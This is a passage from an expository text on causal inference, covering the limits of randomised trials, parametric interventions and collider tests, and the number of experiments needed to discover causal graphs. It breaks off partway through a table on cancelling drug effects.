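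Randomising gives a known error rate and removes the need to study the person who chose the groups. Urbach and Worrall are right that it does not make groups alike in every respect, and that researchers can learn a lot from a non-random rule they understand well. But their conclusion that there is no reason to randomise does not follow from these points.

### What can go wrong after the toss

Randomisation deals with causes already present when the experimenter assigns the treatments. Fisher claimed that it gave a complete guarantee only if the treatments were the last stage that could affect the result, and he warned experimenters against introducing other differences along with the treatment. Knowing who got the drug is one such difference, so many trials use dummy pills.

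Patients may also not follow their random assignment, and researchers then have to compare them by the group they were assigned to, as Angrist did with the draft lottery. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, but only half the patients assigned to it take it. The comparison shows a benefit of 10 points, because it measures the effect of being offered the drug.

Dropout can make a useless drug appear to work, even if the original groups were perfectly balanced. Suppose 40 of 100 patients recover in each group, but 20 of those who do not recover on the drug leave the trial. Among the patients who remain, the recovery rate is 50% (40 of 80) with the drug and 40% (40 of 100) without it.

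A treatment can also spill over from one group to the other. A vaccine that stops people from passing on a disease protects their unvaccinated neighbours too, so comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. Researchers sometimes randomise whole villages to reduce this problem.

### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Randomisation determines which participants in a trial get the treatment, but it does not determine who takes part. The participants are usually what Baetu, in *Causal Inference in Biomedical Research*, calls a convenience sample, meaning patients whom the researchers could recruit and who met the entry rules. Those rules often exclude people who are very old or have other illnesses, even though doctors may later give them the drug.

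This matters when the treatment's effect depends on something that varies between populations. Suppose a drug cures 40% of people who have a certain enzyme and nobody else. If half the trial's participants have the enzyme, the drug will cure 20% of those who take it. In a country where one person in ten has it, the drug will cure 4%. The trial's result was correct, and a larger trial of the same population would have confirmed it, but the cure rate depends on how common the enzyme is as well as on the drug.

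In 2018, Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton criticised randomised trials partly because of this problem with extrapolation. In a separate piece, Cartwright describes predicting that something "will work for us" as "(way) beyond statistics". That prediction requires knowing which other factors the treatment needs to work, which Fuller calls support factors, and how common they are in the new population. Deaton and Cartwright also argue that a preference for trials that ignore prior knowledge holds back scientific progress, though they accept that randomising is the lesser evil when experimenters disagree about what matters. Martinez and Teira reply that trials can use prior knowledge, for instance by matching patients on known causes first.

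### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Researchers can establish causes without randomising. Laboratory biologists often work with cells that are almost exact copies of one another, and Baetu argues that if two samples are alike, treating one of them is enough to show what the treatment does. If a disease has always killed everyone who caught it and one treated patient recovers, researchers can also attribute the recovery to the treatment without randomising. But if 80% of patients recover anyway, one recovery is almost no evidence that the treatment works. Even 20 recoveries out of 20 would happen about 1% of the time with a useless drug, and more often if a doctor had picked the healthiest patients.

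Randomising is not sufficient either, since the coin toss must also affect the outcome only through the treatment. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, argues that randomising does not guarantee that the treatment caused whatever difference appears between the groups, because many other things affect that difference. Repeating the trial reduces the risk of being misled by chance, but it does not correct a flaw in the design. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.25% chance of passing two independent ones. Maziarz notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires two positive late-stage trials before it approves a drug.

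Senn calls randomisation "valuable but not essential", and its value depends on how much experimenters already know. *The origin of randomization* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who suggested this as a reason why early randomised experiments were common in telepathy research. Investigators had no idea what else might cause a correct guess, and they had good reason to suspect fraud.

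## Interventions that shift a variable without cutting its causes

Assigning people's incomes at random would be a good way to test whether income affects health, but it would be enormously expensive, and some participants would have to live on too little. Eberhardt and Scheines suggest adding $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes instead. Each person's income would still depend on education and family background, as well as on the experimenter's payment.

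A parametric, or soft, intervention changes a variable without cutting it off from its causes. It gives an experimenter less control than a structural intervention, but it can sometimes reveal more, because the causes' influence on the variable can still be observed.

### Adding to incomes and assigning them

While the intervention variable, I, is on, a parametric intervention changes how the probabilities of the target's values depend on the target's usual causes, but doesn't remove that dependence. Its definition is otherwise the same as that of a structural intervention.

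For family background (B), income (M) and health (H), the products are

No intervention: P(B) × P(M | B) × P(H | B, M)

Incomes assigned by lot: P(B) × P(M | I = on) × P(H | B, M)

$10,000 added: P(B) × P(M | B, I = on) × P(H | B, M)

Suppose people from poor families earn $20,000 and people from rich families earn $60,000. Each extra $1,000 of income raises a person's health score by 0.2 points, and coming from a rich family adds another 10 points in ways that don't depend on their income. The high earners score 18 points more than the low earners, or 0.45 points per $1,000, which is more than twice the true effect of income.

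If an experimenter assigns the two incomes by lot, the groups differ by 8 points, or 0.2 per $1,000. If the experimenter instead tosses a coin to decide who gets an extra $10,000, those who get it score 2 points more, which is also 0.2 per $1,000. But rich families still have higher incomes in the second experiment, so the experimenter has to compare those who got the extra money with those who didn't, because comparing people by income would be as misleading as before.

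An intervention can't add an amount to a variable that has only two values, so it has to change the probability of each value. If 80% of careful patients and 30% of other patients normally take a drug, reminder letters might raise those figures to 90% and 50%. Carefulness would still make a difference, though a smaller one. Eberhardt and Scheines regard structural and parametric interventions as opposite ends of a continuum, and letters that raised both figures to nearly 100% would be close to the structural end.

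### When cutting the causes is not an option

Besides cost and ethics, a third reason to use a parametric intervention is that a structural one may be impossible. The philosopher John Campbell's *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* applies theories like Woodward's to the mind. Eberhardt and Scheines report his argument that nobody can perform a structural intervention on a mental state. An experimenter can persuade someone that a pill will help, but the new belief will depend partly on the person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If it did not, it would be questionable whether the believer was still the same person. According to Kaiserman's *Interventionism and mental surgery* (2018), Campbell thinks interventionism needs amending before it applies to psychology.

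The claim about persuasion is convincing, and it is the one that matters for most experiments. The claim about personal identity is less convincing, because a head injury might leave someone with a belief unrelated to anything they thought before, and we would normally say that the same person now believed something odd.

Persuasion also tends to change more than one thing. Telling patients that a pill usually works might make them calmer as well as more hopeful. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be both soft and "fat-handed", meaning they affect several variables at once, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for inferring causes from such interventions.

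Some parametric interventions are also hard to carry out. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives an abstract example that is "easier described than implemented". A concrete version would be to raise the chance of taking a drug from 80% to 85% among careful patients who got a letter, without affecting anyone else. A clinic that doesn't measure carefulness cannot identify those patients. It could, however, assign the drug by coin toss without knowing why patients normally take it.

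It can even be unclear what counts as the same parametric intervention in two different graphs. If letters affect who takes the drug, an experimenter could change how patients with letters behave and leave the others alone. In a graph where letters have no effect, there is no difference between patients with and without letters to adjust. Adding $10,000 to incomes avoids these problems because the experimenter can do it without knowing what else affects income.

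### The collider test

A parametric intervention can show the direction of the arrows connected to its target. Suppose an arrow joins X and Y, and an experimenter tosses a coin, I, to decide whether to shift X. If Y causes X, then I → X ← Y is an unshielded collider, so the toss is independent of Y overall but depends on it among cases with the same value of X. If X causes Y, then I → X → Y is a chain, so the toss and Y are dependent even without holding X fixed.

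Eberhardt and Scheines demonstrate the method on a graph in which A causes B and C, and C causes B. The building with the fire alarm has this structure, since fire (A) causes smoke (C) and both set off the alarm (B). Suppose the investigator shifts the fire and the alarm in the same experiment instead of setting them. Each morning, she tosses one coin to decide whether to leave out oily rags, which make a fire more likely, and a second coin to decide whether to turn up the alarm's sensitivity. Faulty wiring can still start fires, and the alarm still responds to heat and smoke.

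1. Fire, smoke and the alarm are dependent in pairs, whatever else the investigator holds fixed. An arrow therefore joins each pair. Ordinary records would show this too, but would leave six possible graphs.
2. The sensitivity toss is independent of fire, but depends on it among days when the alarm rings. The alarm is therefore an unshielded collider between the toss and fire, which means that fire causes the alarm.
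3. The sensitivity toss is related to smoke in the same way, so smoke also causes the alarm.
4. The rags toss and smoke are dependent, since there is more smoke on days with rags. Fire is therefore not a collider between them, and the arrow must run from fire to smoke.

Some invented numbers show why the dependence in step 2 appears. Suppose there is a fire on 10% of days. On its normal setting, the alarm rings on 90% of days with a fire and 5% of other days. On the sensitive setting, it rings on 98% of days with a fire and, because of burnt toast, 40% of other days. When the alarm rings, the chance of a fire is 67% on the normal setting but only 21% on the sensitive one. If the alarm caused fires, there would be more fires on sensitive days.

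### How many experiments the test takes

Eberhardt and Scheines prove two theorems about this method, assuming the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency. The first is that when each experiment shifts only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the graph of N variables, and in the worst case all of them are needed. Structural interventions on one variable at a time require the same number.

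N − 1 experiments are enough if each one shifts a different variable. The collider test finds all the direct causes of each shifted variable. The remaining variable doesn't need a test, because any variable that is joined to it by an arrow and isn't caused by it must be one of its causes. With one fewer experiment, two variables would go unshifted, and the data might not show which way an arrow between them points.

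According to the other theorem, a single experiment is enough if the experimenter can shift many variables independently at once. Shifting a variable removes no arrows, so the experimenter can run all N − 1 experiments together without one interfering with another. For ten variables, one experiment with nine coins replaces nine experiments. With structural interventions on several variables at once, the number of experiments needed still grows with the logarithm of N, because these interventions erase the arrows between their targets.

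Separate coin tosses have to determine the rags and the alarm's sensitivity. If one toss determined both, it would directly affect both fire and the alarm. It could not form an unshielded collider with them, so the direction of the arrow between fire and the alarm would stay unknown. The shifts also have to vary. If everyone in the income study got $10,000, there would be no groups to compare, but giving people different amounts would work.

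In an appendix, Eberhardt and Scheines point out that a structural intervention can also produce a collider if the records include cases where the experimenter left the variable alone. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a clinic assigns a patient's treatment or lets the patient choose. Data from the patients who choose show that carefulness is connected with treatment, and data from the others show the direction of the causal arrow. So part of the advantage of parametric interventions depends on what counts as one experiment.

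The number of experiments also doesn't show how much data each one needs. Parametric interventions require more tests of independence, with more variables held fixed, so they need larger samples to be equally reliable. If an arrow joins every pair among ten variables, an investigator can establish this only by checking that each pair stays dependent whichever of the other eight variables they hold fixed. With 45 pairs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose the variables held fixed, that takes 11,520 tests. If every variable has two values, holding all eight fixed also divides the records into 256 groups, so 1,000 records would give an average of about four per group.

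### Hidden common causes

Unlike a structural intervention, a parametric one leaves the target's hidden confounders in place. Whether this prevents an experimenter from finding the causal graph depends on the case.

With two variables, interventions of this kind can show whether either affects the other, even when the two share an unmeasured cause. Suppose nobody has recorded family background, which affects both income and health. An experimenter tosses one coin to decide who gets extra money and another to decide who gets a free vaccine that improves health. If the people who got money turn out healthier, income affects health. If the people who got the vaccine turn out richer, health affects income. If neither happens, the association between income and health comes entirely from a hidden cause.

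Both coins are necessary. If the experimenter gave out only money and it made no difference to health, health might still affect income.

Eberhardt and Scheines also give a pair of three-variable graphs that parametric interventions cannot tell apart. In a version with diet as the extra variable, income affects diet and diet affects health in both graphs, but income also affects health directly in only one. Each pair of variables has a hidden common cause. The experimenter shifts each variable according to its own coin flip.

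Extra money changes health in both graphs, because it changes diet. Comparing only people with the same diet doesn't help, because diet is a collider between the money and the hidden cause of diet and health. Drug-taking was a collider between the clinic's letters and carefulness in the same way. Comparing only people with the same income creates the same problem with the hidden cause of income and health. Eberhardt and Scheines used a computer program to check all the other combinations and found no independence that distinguishes the graphs.

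An experimenter could find the answer by assigning diets by lot, just as the clinic could by assigning the drug.

Whether this problem arises depends on which causal arrow is in doubt. If the question were whether diet affects health, shifting people's diet would answer it, because their health would change only if diet affected it.

### The resemblance to instrumental variables

The Vietnam draft lottery was a parametric intervention on military service, because it only partly determined who served. Eberhardt, both alone and with Scheines, notes that such interventions closely resemble economists' instrumental variables. The main difference is in how people use them. Economists usually assume they know the order of the variables, for example that service could affect later earnings but not the reverse. They use the instrument to find out whether there is an effect, while Eberhardt and Scheines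 also use it to find out which way the effect runs.

Economists also use instruments to measure the size of an effect, which can sometimes answer a question that independences leave open. Suppose that all effects in the diet example are linear and the same for everyone. Giving people $10,000 raises their diet score by 4 points and their health score by 2. A separate programme of vegetable vouchers shows that each extra point of diet score raises the health score by 0.3. Diet then accounts for 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 of the 2 points, so income must add the other 0.8 by another route. This calculation works despite the hidden causes, but it relies on assumptions about the form of the effects that Eberhardt and Scheines do not make.

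A weak shift also requires more data. In the invented figures for the draft lottery, an effect of $2,000 a year produced a difference of only $300. If earnings vary by the same amount in both cases, detecting a $300 difference takes about (2,000 ÷ 300)², or 44, times as many men as detecting a $2,000 difference.

### When nobody knows what the intervention changed

So far the experimenter has known which variable each intervention shifts, but in biology this is often untrue. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) note in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* that gene-editing tools can cut DNA at sites other than the intended one. Whether the targets are known is a separate question from whether the intervention is soft. A chemical that completely switches off a few unidentified genes is a structural intervention with unknown targets, whereas injecting a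 cell with extra copies of one gene's RNA is a parametric intervention with a known target, because the cell still regulates the gene as before.

*When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) traces work on learning from changes in how variables respond to their causes to a 2001 paper by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extended Hauser and Bühlmann's criterion for structural interventions to parametric ones with known targets. The extended criterion adds a variable to the graph for each experiment, with arrows to that experiment's targets. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if the resulting graphs have arrows between the same pairs of variables and the same unshielded colliders. If observational data are available and there are no hidden common causes, structural and parametric interventions reveal the directions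 of the same arrows, namely those with exactly one end among an experiment's targets.

Squires and colleagues show that the data can sometimes reveal the targets too. Suppose an alarm rings more often after an electrician visits. If the electrician adjusted the alarm, it now responds differently to heat and smoke, but if the work only made fires more common, it responds as before. In general, a variable was not a target if its probabilities are the same before and after the intervention when the investigator holds some set of other variables fixed. It was a target if they differ whichever variables the investigator holds fixed.

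Squires and colleagues prove that an investigator who doesn't know which variables were targeted can learn as much about the causal graph as one who does. The result holds given observational data for comparison, causal sufficiency (no unmeasured common causes), and a form of faithfulness under which a change to a target shows up in every such comparison.

They also show that the faithfulness assumption is necessary, using an example that works equally well for the 80% table. Suppose that after some unknown change, X and Y agree only 60% of the time, but each is still 1 in half of cases. It could be that X causes Y and the change made Y less responsive to X, or that Y causes X and the change made X less responsive to Y. Both explanations fit all the data. Knowing that the change affected only Y would rule out the second.

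In simulations with 20 variables, where each experiment affected up to three variables besides its intended target, Squires and colleagues' method recovered the graph better than methods that assumed the targets were known. On measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells, it did about as well without any of the targets as when it was given them. They suggest using it even where nobody has run an experiment, for example by treating a financial crisis as an intervention on stock prices whose targets are unknown.

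Hidden common causes make unknown targets a more serious problem. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, by Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, gives a two-variable example that could describe a town where a factory opens and both income and health change. If the factory directly affected only income, the change in health shows that income affects health. But if the factory might have directly affected both, the same data could also arise if health affects income and not the other way round.

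Jaber and colleagues work out exactly which combinations of graph and targets an investigator cannot distinguish. They also give an algorithm that, with enough data, finds everything those combinations have in common. These results provide some of the tools Eronen found missing, though a psychologist who uses them may often be left with several possible graphs.

Researchers are still extending these methods. *SCOUT* (2026) deals with parametric interventions on unknown targets in systems with feedback loops. Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, estimate the graph and the targets together for structural interventions in linear systems with normally distributed noise. Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, consider experimenters who cannot be sure which variables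 an intervention will affect until they have tried it. Their method requires each intervention to reveal the direction of the arrows at its targets. They note that structural interventions always do, while softer ones do so only under additional conditions.

Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither parametric nor structural interventions are "weaker" or "stronger" in any general sense. They reject the idea that assuming no hidden common causes exactly compensates for using parametric interventions instead of structural ones. Parametric interventions can work without the assumption, as in the two-variable case, and the logarithmic count of experiments for structural interventions depends on it too.

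## How many experiments are needed

Suppose a biologist measures the activity of ten genes, any of which might affect any other. One experiment would reveal the whole causal graph if the biologist could shift nine of the genes independently while leaving their usual causes in place. But randomising a gene's activity hides its causes, so a biologist who randomises genes has to run several experiments and choose which genes to randomise in each.

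Eberhardt and colleagues looked for the smallest number of experiments that is certain to reveal the graph, whatever it turns out to be.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, prove that nine experiments are enough for ten genes. The proof assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and no loops, and that each experiment returns the true independences. They calculate that testing each pair of genes separately, by randomising one while holding the other eight fixed at every combination of their values in turn, could take 45 × 3⁸ = 295,245 experiments if each gene has three levels of activity.

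### What one experiment shows about a pair

For any two variables, X and Y, an experiment provides one of three tests:

- A directional test randomises exactly one of them. Suppose the investigator randomises X. If Y depends on X whatever else the investigator holds fixed, X directly causes Y. If not, either Y causes X or no arrow joins them.
- An adjacency test randomises neither. It shows whether an arrow joins X and Y, but often not which way the arrow points.
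- A zero-information test randomises both, which erases any arrow between them.

A single directional test is enough if the investigator happens to randomise the cause. Guaranteeing an answer requires either a directional test and an adjacency test, or two directional tests, one randomising X and the other Y. Unshielded colliders sometimes reveal an arrow's direction without an experiment, but a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has none, so a guarantee can't depend on them.

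An experiment that randomises K of N variables provides K × (N − K) directional tests, so randomising half the variables gives the most. Eight variables form 28 pairs. Randomising one variable gives 7 directional tests and 21 adjacency tests, while randomising four gives 16 directional tests, 6 adjacency tests and 6 zero-information tests.

### One variable at a time

Suppose an investigator randomises all but one of N variables, each in its own experiment. For any two of the randomised variables, this gives a directional test each way. For the remaining variable and any one of the others, it gives a directional test when that other variable is randomised and an adjacency test when a third variable is randomised. So N − 1 experiments are enough if N is greater than 2.

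With only two variables, there is no third to randomise, and two experiments may be necessary. If investigators start by randomising X and find no dependence, Y might still cause X. If they start by observing both variables and find a dependence, they don't know its direction.

For larger N, fewer than N − 1 experiments can leave the direction of an arrow undecided, for the same reason as with parametric interventions. In the worst case, this is true even if the investigator chooses each experiment in light of earlier results. Eberhardt and colleagues show why by imagining a game against an opponent who can choose the graph during play, as long as all the results stay consistent. Whichever variable the investigator randomises, the opponent reports that it affects none of the variables still to be randomised and that an arrow joins every pair of those, so the investigator learns nothing about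 the directions of the arrows among them. After N − 2 rounds, two variables remain, and the arrow between them could point either way.

An investigator who happens to randomise the right variable first can need fewer experiments. If the only arrows in the causal graph run from X to Y and from X to Z, randomising X reveals the whole graph, while starting with Y or Z requires a second experiment.

The proof also implies that an investigator who starts with passive observation, and counts it as an experiment, will sometimes need N experiments instead of N − 1. The single-variable experiments already provide all the adjacency tests, so observing first adds none.

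### Many variables at once

Randomising several variables independently in the same experiment reduces the number dramatically. Number eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111, and in each experiment randomise those that have a 1 in the corresponding position:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 2 | 010, 011, 110, 111 |
| 3 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |

Any two of the numbers differ in at least one position, so every pair gets a directional test. Most pairs also get the second test they need. For example, experiment 1 randomises 100 but not 010, and experiment 2 does the reverse, which tests that pair in both directions. Experiment 2 randomises neither 001 nor 101, so it provides an adjacency test for them.

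Variable 111 is the exception, because all three experiments randomise it and so hide its causes. A fourth experiment that randomises nothing solves this by testing every pair of variables for adjacency. With only seven variables, the investigator can leave the number 111 unused, so three experiments are enough.

The same reasoning gives the general rule. With m experiments there are 2ᵐ different binary numbers, and the one made up entirely of 1s is unusable, so m experiments are enough for up to 2ᵐ − 1 variables. Turned around, N variables take

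log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1

experiments. That is four for eight variables, seven for 100 and ten for 1,000.

No fixed plan can guarantee success with fewer experiments. Suppose two variables had the same number, so that every experiment either randomised both or left both alone. If an arrow joins every pair of variables, the graph defines a single causal order, and these two might be next to each other in that order. Swapping them would then change none of the results.

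Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions*, prove that an investigator who follows a deterministic rule must still separate every pair in this way, even when adapting to earlier results. They also report that if the investigator chooses the variables partly at random, then with high probability the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of N.

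To see how chance helps, suppose an arrow joins every pair among 1,000 variables, and the investigator knows this from observation but doesn't know which way the arrows point. If the investigator picks 500 variables to randomise by a fixed rule, they might be the last 500 in the causal order. The experiment would then separate the two halves but reveal nothing about the order within either. If the investigator instead tosses a coin for each variable, the randomised variables will be scattered through the order. Variables will remain unsorted only where neighbours in the order got the same result, and the longest run of identical results in 1,000 tosses is usually about ten. The opponent in the game can no longer prepare a graph that defeats the plan, because nobody knows the coin results in advance.

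Chance can reduce the number of experiments only up to a point. If the investigator never randomises either of two variables that are adjacent in the causal order, their order stays unknown, so the investigator has to randomise about half of the variables at some point. When each experiment can randomise only one variable, this takes about N/2 experiments for N variables.

### When each experiment can randomise only a few

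The binary method randomises up to half the variables at once, which is often impractical. A geneticist may be able to alter four genes in a cell but not 500.

Eberhardt and colleagues give a method for experiments that can randomise at most k variables, where k is less than half of N. It takes

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

experiments. For 16 variables and a limit of four, this is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, compared with 15 if the investigator randomises one variable at a time and 5 if there is no limit. The investigator divides the variables into four groups of four and proceeds as follows:

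1. Randomise one whole group in each of the first three experiments. Every pair of variables from different groups now has both the tests it needs, and every pair within a group has had an adjacency test.
2. Sort out the directions within the groups. A group of four needs two experiments, each of which randomises two of its members. Two groups can share an experiment without exceeding the limit of four, so the four groups take four experiments.

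Eberhardt and colleagues thought this number was also necessary in the worst case, but six experiments are enough. In *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) found that mathematicians had been solving the same problem since the 1960s, under the name of separating systems, and had much better bounds. Their method gives each variable a different list of experiments that randomise it, using the shortest lists first.

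One of the 16 variables has an empty schedule, and six have one experiment each, with no experiment repeated. The other nine each have a different combination of two experiments, one from the first three and one from the last three, and there are exactly nine such combinations. Each experiment therefore randomises 1 + 3 = 4 variables. Every pair of variables gets a directional test because no two schedules are the same, and an adjacency test because two schedules together cover at most four of the six experiments.

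Five experiments would not be enough. One variable could be left unrandomised in every experiment and five could be randomised in just one experiment each, but the other ten would each need to be randomised in at least two. That requires at least 25 randomisations, and five experiments with a limit of four each allow only 20.

### Hidden causes, loops and imperfect data

These numbers are idealised, so Eberhardt and colleagues describe them as a standard for judging practical methods. The calculations leave out sample size and rest on the assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, loops or selection of cases, and that all the cases come from a single causal system. If the sample mixes two kinds of patient whose bodies work differently, the kind of patient acts as a hidden cause.

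Hidden causes undermine the adjacency test, because two variables can be dependent without an arrow between them. They can also make the order of experiments matter. Suppose income affects health only through diet, and a hidden factor affects both diet and health. Assigning incomes at random shows that income affects both, but not whether it also affects health directly. If the investigator then assigns diets at random, income no longer makes a difference to health, which rules out a direct effect. An investigator who randomised health second instead would need a third experiment, whereas two are always enough for three variables when nothing is hidden.

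If a causal graph can contain loops, finding that X causes Y does not rule out that Y causes X. Two graphs with loops can also imply the same independences even though their arrows join different pairs of variables, so an adjacency test may not show which pairs have arrows.

An investigator can deal with both problems by running N experiments, each randomising all the variables except one. Each experiment shows which variables directly cause the one left alone. This plan is demanding because, with 100 variables, every experiment has to randomise 99.

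Hyttinen and colleagues show that far fewer experiments are enough if all effects are linear. In a linear system, effects multiply along a route and add up across routes, so an investigator can calculate direct effects from total ones without assumptions about hidden causes, loops or faithfulness. For every pair of variables X and Y, the experiments must include one that randomises X but not Y and another that randomises Y but not X.

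No variable's schedule, meaning its list of experiments, may contain all of another's. Four experiments allow six such schedules: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. According to a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, a given number of experiments can cover the most variables when each schedule contains half the experiments, rounded down if necessary. Nine experiments allow 126 schedules of four, which is enough for 100 variables.

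| Variables | One at a time, no hidden causes or loops | Any number at once, no hidden causes or loops | Any number at once, hidden causes and loops allowed, linear effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 13 |

Hyttinen and colleagues suggest that it may often be worth running a few extra experiments to avoid doubtful assumptions. That seems right where linearity is a reasonable approximation, since two more experiments are a small burden if they remove the need to assume that there are no hidden variables. But linearity is also a strong assumption, and an investigator who is unsure about it may only be replacing one doubtful assumption with another.

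### Starting from observational records

An investigator who already has observational data often needs far fewer experiments than these worst cases require. The data show which pairs of variables have arrows between them, so the experiments only have to determine the directions that are still unknown.

*Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) proves that if the largest clique contains c variables, then log₂ c further experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary. A clique here is a group of variables in which every pair is joined by an arrow of unknown direction. Eberhardt had conjectured this result in 2008.

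The method is a variation on the binary numbering. The investigator colours the variables so that no undecided arrow joins two of the same colour, then numbers the colours instead of the individual variables. In the graphs that observation leaves undecided, c colours are always enough.

In the earlier example of nine variables in a row, each linked only to its neighbours and with no colliders, the largest clique has two members, so one experiment is enough. The investigator randomises every other variable. Each link then has exactly one randomised end, which reveals its direction. One experiment would also be enough for a row of 1,000 variables.

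Other background knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed. If a biologist already knows that two genes have no connection, there is no need to test that pair. But finding the smallest set of experiments for an arbitrary list of remaining pairs is an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Hauser and Bühlmann's method is fast because observation leaves only graphs of a special kind.

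### Choosing the next experiment

Investigators who have to work with one or two variables at a time can still choose them well. Murphy, in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure*, treats this as a decision problem. The investigator starts with a probability for every possible graph, given the data so far. For each available intervention, *a*, the investigator considers each result, *y*, that might follow, works out how probable each graph, *g*, would then be, and calculates

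V(a) = Σ P(y | a) × [Σ P(g | a, y) × log P(g | a, y)]

The outer sum runs over results and the inner sum over graphs. V is zero or negative, and it is closest to zero for the intervention that is expected to leave the investigator least uncertain. The investigator performs that intervention, updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation.

If the nine graphs that observation leaves possible for the nine variables in a row are equally probable, the uncertainty is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

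- Setting the middle variable identifies the graph with probability 1/9 and otherwise leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits. The expected uncertainty is 8/9 × 2 = 1.78 bits.
- Setting a variable at the end identifies the graph with probability 1/9 and otherwise leaves eight possibilities, or 3 bits. The expected uncertainty is 8/9 × 3 = 2.67 bits.

The rule therefore chooses the middle.

This rule requires a lot of calculation. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so Murphy used a random sample of graphs instead of the full list. In simulations on standard test networks with five or eight variables, choosing interventions by this rule found the structure much faster than random interventions or passive observation. With 12 variables, it did no better than random intervention, and Murphy suspected that the program had not sampled graphs for long enough.

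Murphy also tested the programs' predictions on the eight-variable network. The program that only observed was at first slightly better at predicting further observations, even though it had the wrong graph. The programs that had intervened were better at predicting the effects of further interventions.

Tong and Koller's *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks* (2001) developed a similar approach. According to Murphy, their program samples causal orders instead of graphs, which makes it faster because there are far fewer orders than graphs. It measures uncertainty separately for each pair of variables and adds up the results, whereas Murphy's rule considers the graph as a whole and makes it easier to include prior knowledge about its structure.

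Hauser and Bühlmann propose two strategies that don't use probabilities over graphs. The first sets one variable at a time, choosing the variable that will reveal the direction of the most additional arrows in the worst case. The second sets any number of variables at once and aims to halve the largest clique with each experiment.

Picking the best next experiment does not always lead to the shortest series. In one of Hauser and Bühlmann's examples, the single-variable strategy takes three experiments to find a graph of nine variables, although two would have been enough with a different first choice. Murphy's rule also optimizes only the next experiment.

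Hauser and Bühlmann compared strategies on 4,000 simulated systems with 10 to 40 variables, starting from observational data. When they assumed perfect data, both of their strategies beat random choice, but much of the gain over completely random choice came from avoiding variables whose arrows all had known directions. Picking the variable with the most neighbours did about as well as their single-variable strategy. The clique-halving strategy needed the fewest experiments, but it set slightly more variables in total than random choice among variables with undecided arrows.

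With realistic amounts of data, the choice of experiment mattered less. In systems of 30 variables with 50 samples per experiment, random interventions did as well as carefully chosen ones, because most errors came from misjudging the data. Careful choice had a noticeable advantage with 5,000 samples. An investigator with little data may therefore gain more from collecting more samples per experiment than from choosing the experiments carefully.

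### Typical graphs

The worst-case numbers are how many experiments it takes to find every arrow in the least favourable graph. An investigator who can leave a few arrows undecided may need far fewer.

For example, suppose an investigator knows from observation that an arrow joins every pair among 100 variables. Finding all 4,950 directions could take 99 single-variable experiments. Tossing a coin for each variable to decide whether to experiment on it would take about 50. An arrow's direction would then stay unknown only if the two variables it joins, and every variable between them in the causal order, went untested. On average this is true of 49 arrows, or about 1%, and the remaining experiments would go towards finding their directions.

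Other researchers have studied random graphs, in which chance determines where the arrows are. Katz and colleagues showed in 2019 that if an investigator chooses single-variable experiments optimally and there are no hidden causes, measures such as the number of undecided arrows approach fixed limits as these graphs get larger.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers investigators who choose the variables at random and allows for hidden causes. Instead of ordinary faithfulness, it assumes that setting X changes the distribution of Y by a detectable amount whenever there is a route along the arrows from X to Y, and not otherwise. It measures the share of arrows whose direction the investigator fails to recover, and the results depend on the kind of graph:

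- In dense graphs, where any two variables have the same fixed chance of an arrow between them, the expected share falls towards zero in proportion to 1/N.
- In sparse graphs, where the number of arrows grows only in proportion to the number of variables, the expected share need not fall. But it varies less from graph to graph as N grows, so an investigator can predict it more reliably.
- In graphs with a few highly connected hubs, the expected share again need not fall, and it becomes more predictable as long as the hubs are not too dominant. Many researchers think that gene networks have roughly this form.

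The densest possible graph is the worst case for a guarantee, but this is compatible with the result for dense graphs, because they have so many arrows that the few undecided ones are a tiny share. For sparse graphs and hubs, the share of errors is predictable but can still be large. In the paper's simulations, though, it often fell to almost nothing as the graphs grew.

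## When experiments still leave the structure open

The counts in the previous section mostly assume that no effects cancel, that each experiment changes only the variables the experimenter chose, and that the graph has no loops. When these assumptions fail, an investigator can run every available experiment and still infer the wrong graph.

### Effects that cancel

A drug that helps by one route and harms by another can look useless in a flawless trial. Eberhardt gives a set of probabilities that would fit a drug that fights an infection but also causes internal bleeding:

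| | Chance of bleeding | Recovery with bleeding | Recovery without bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 68.75% | 60% | 92% |
| No drug | 21.88% | 20% | 84% |

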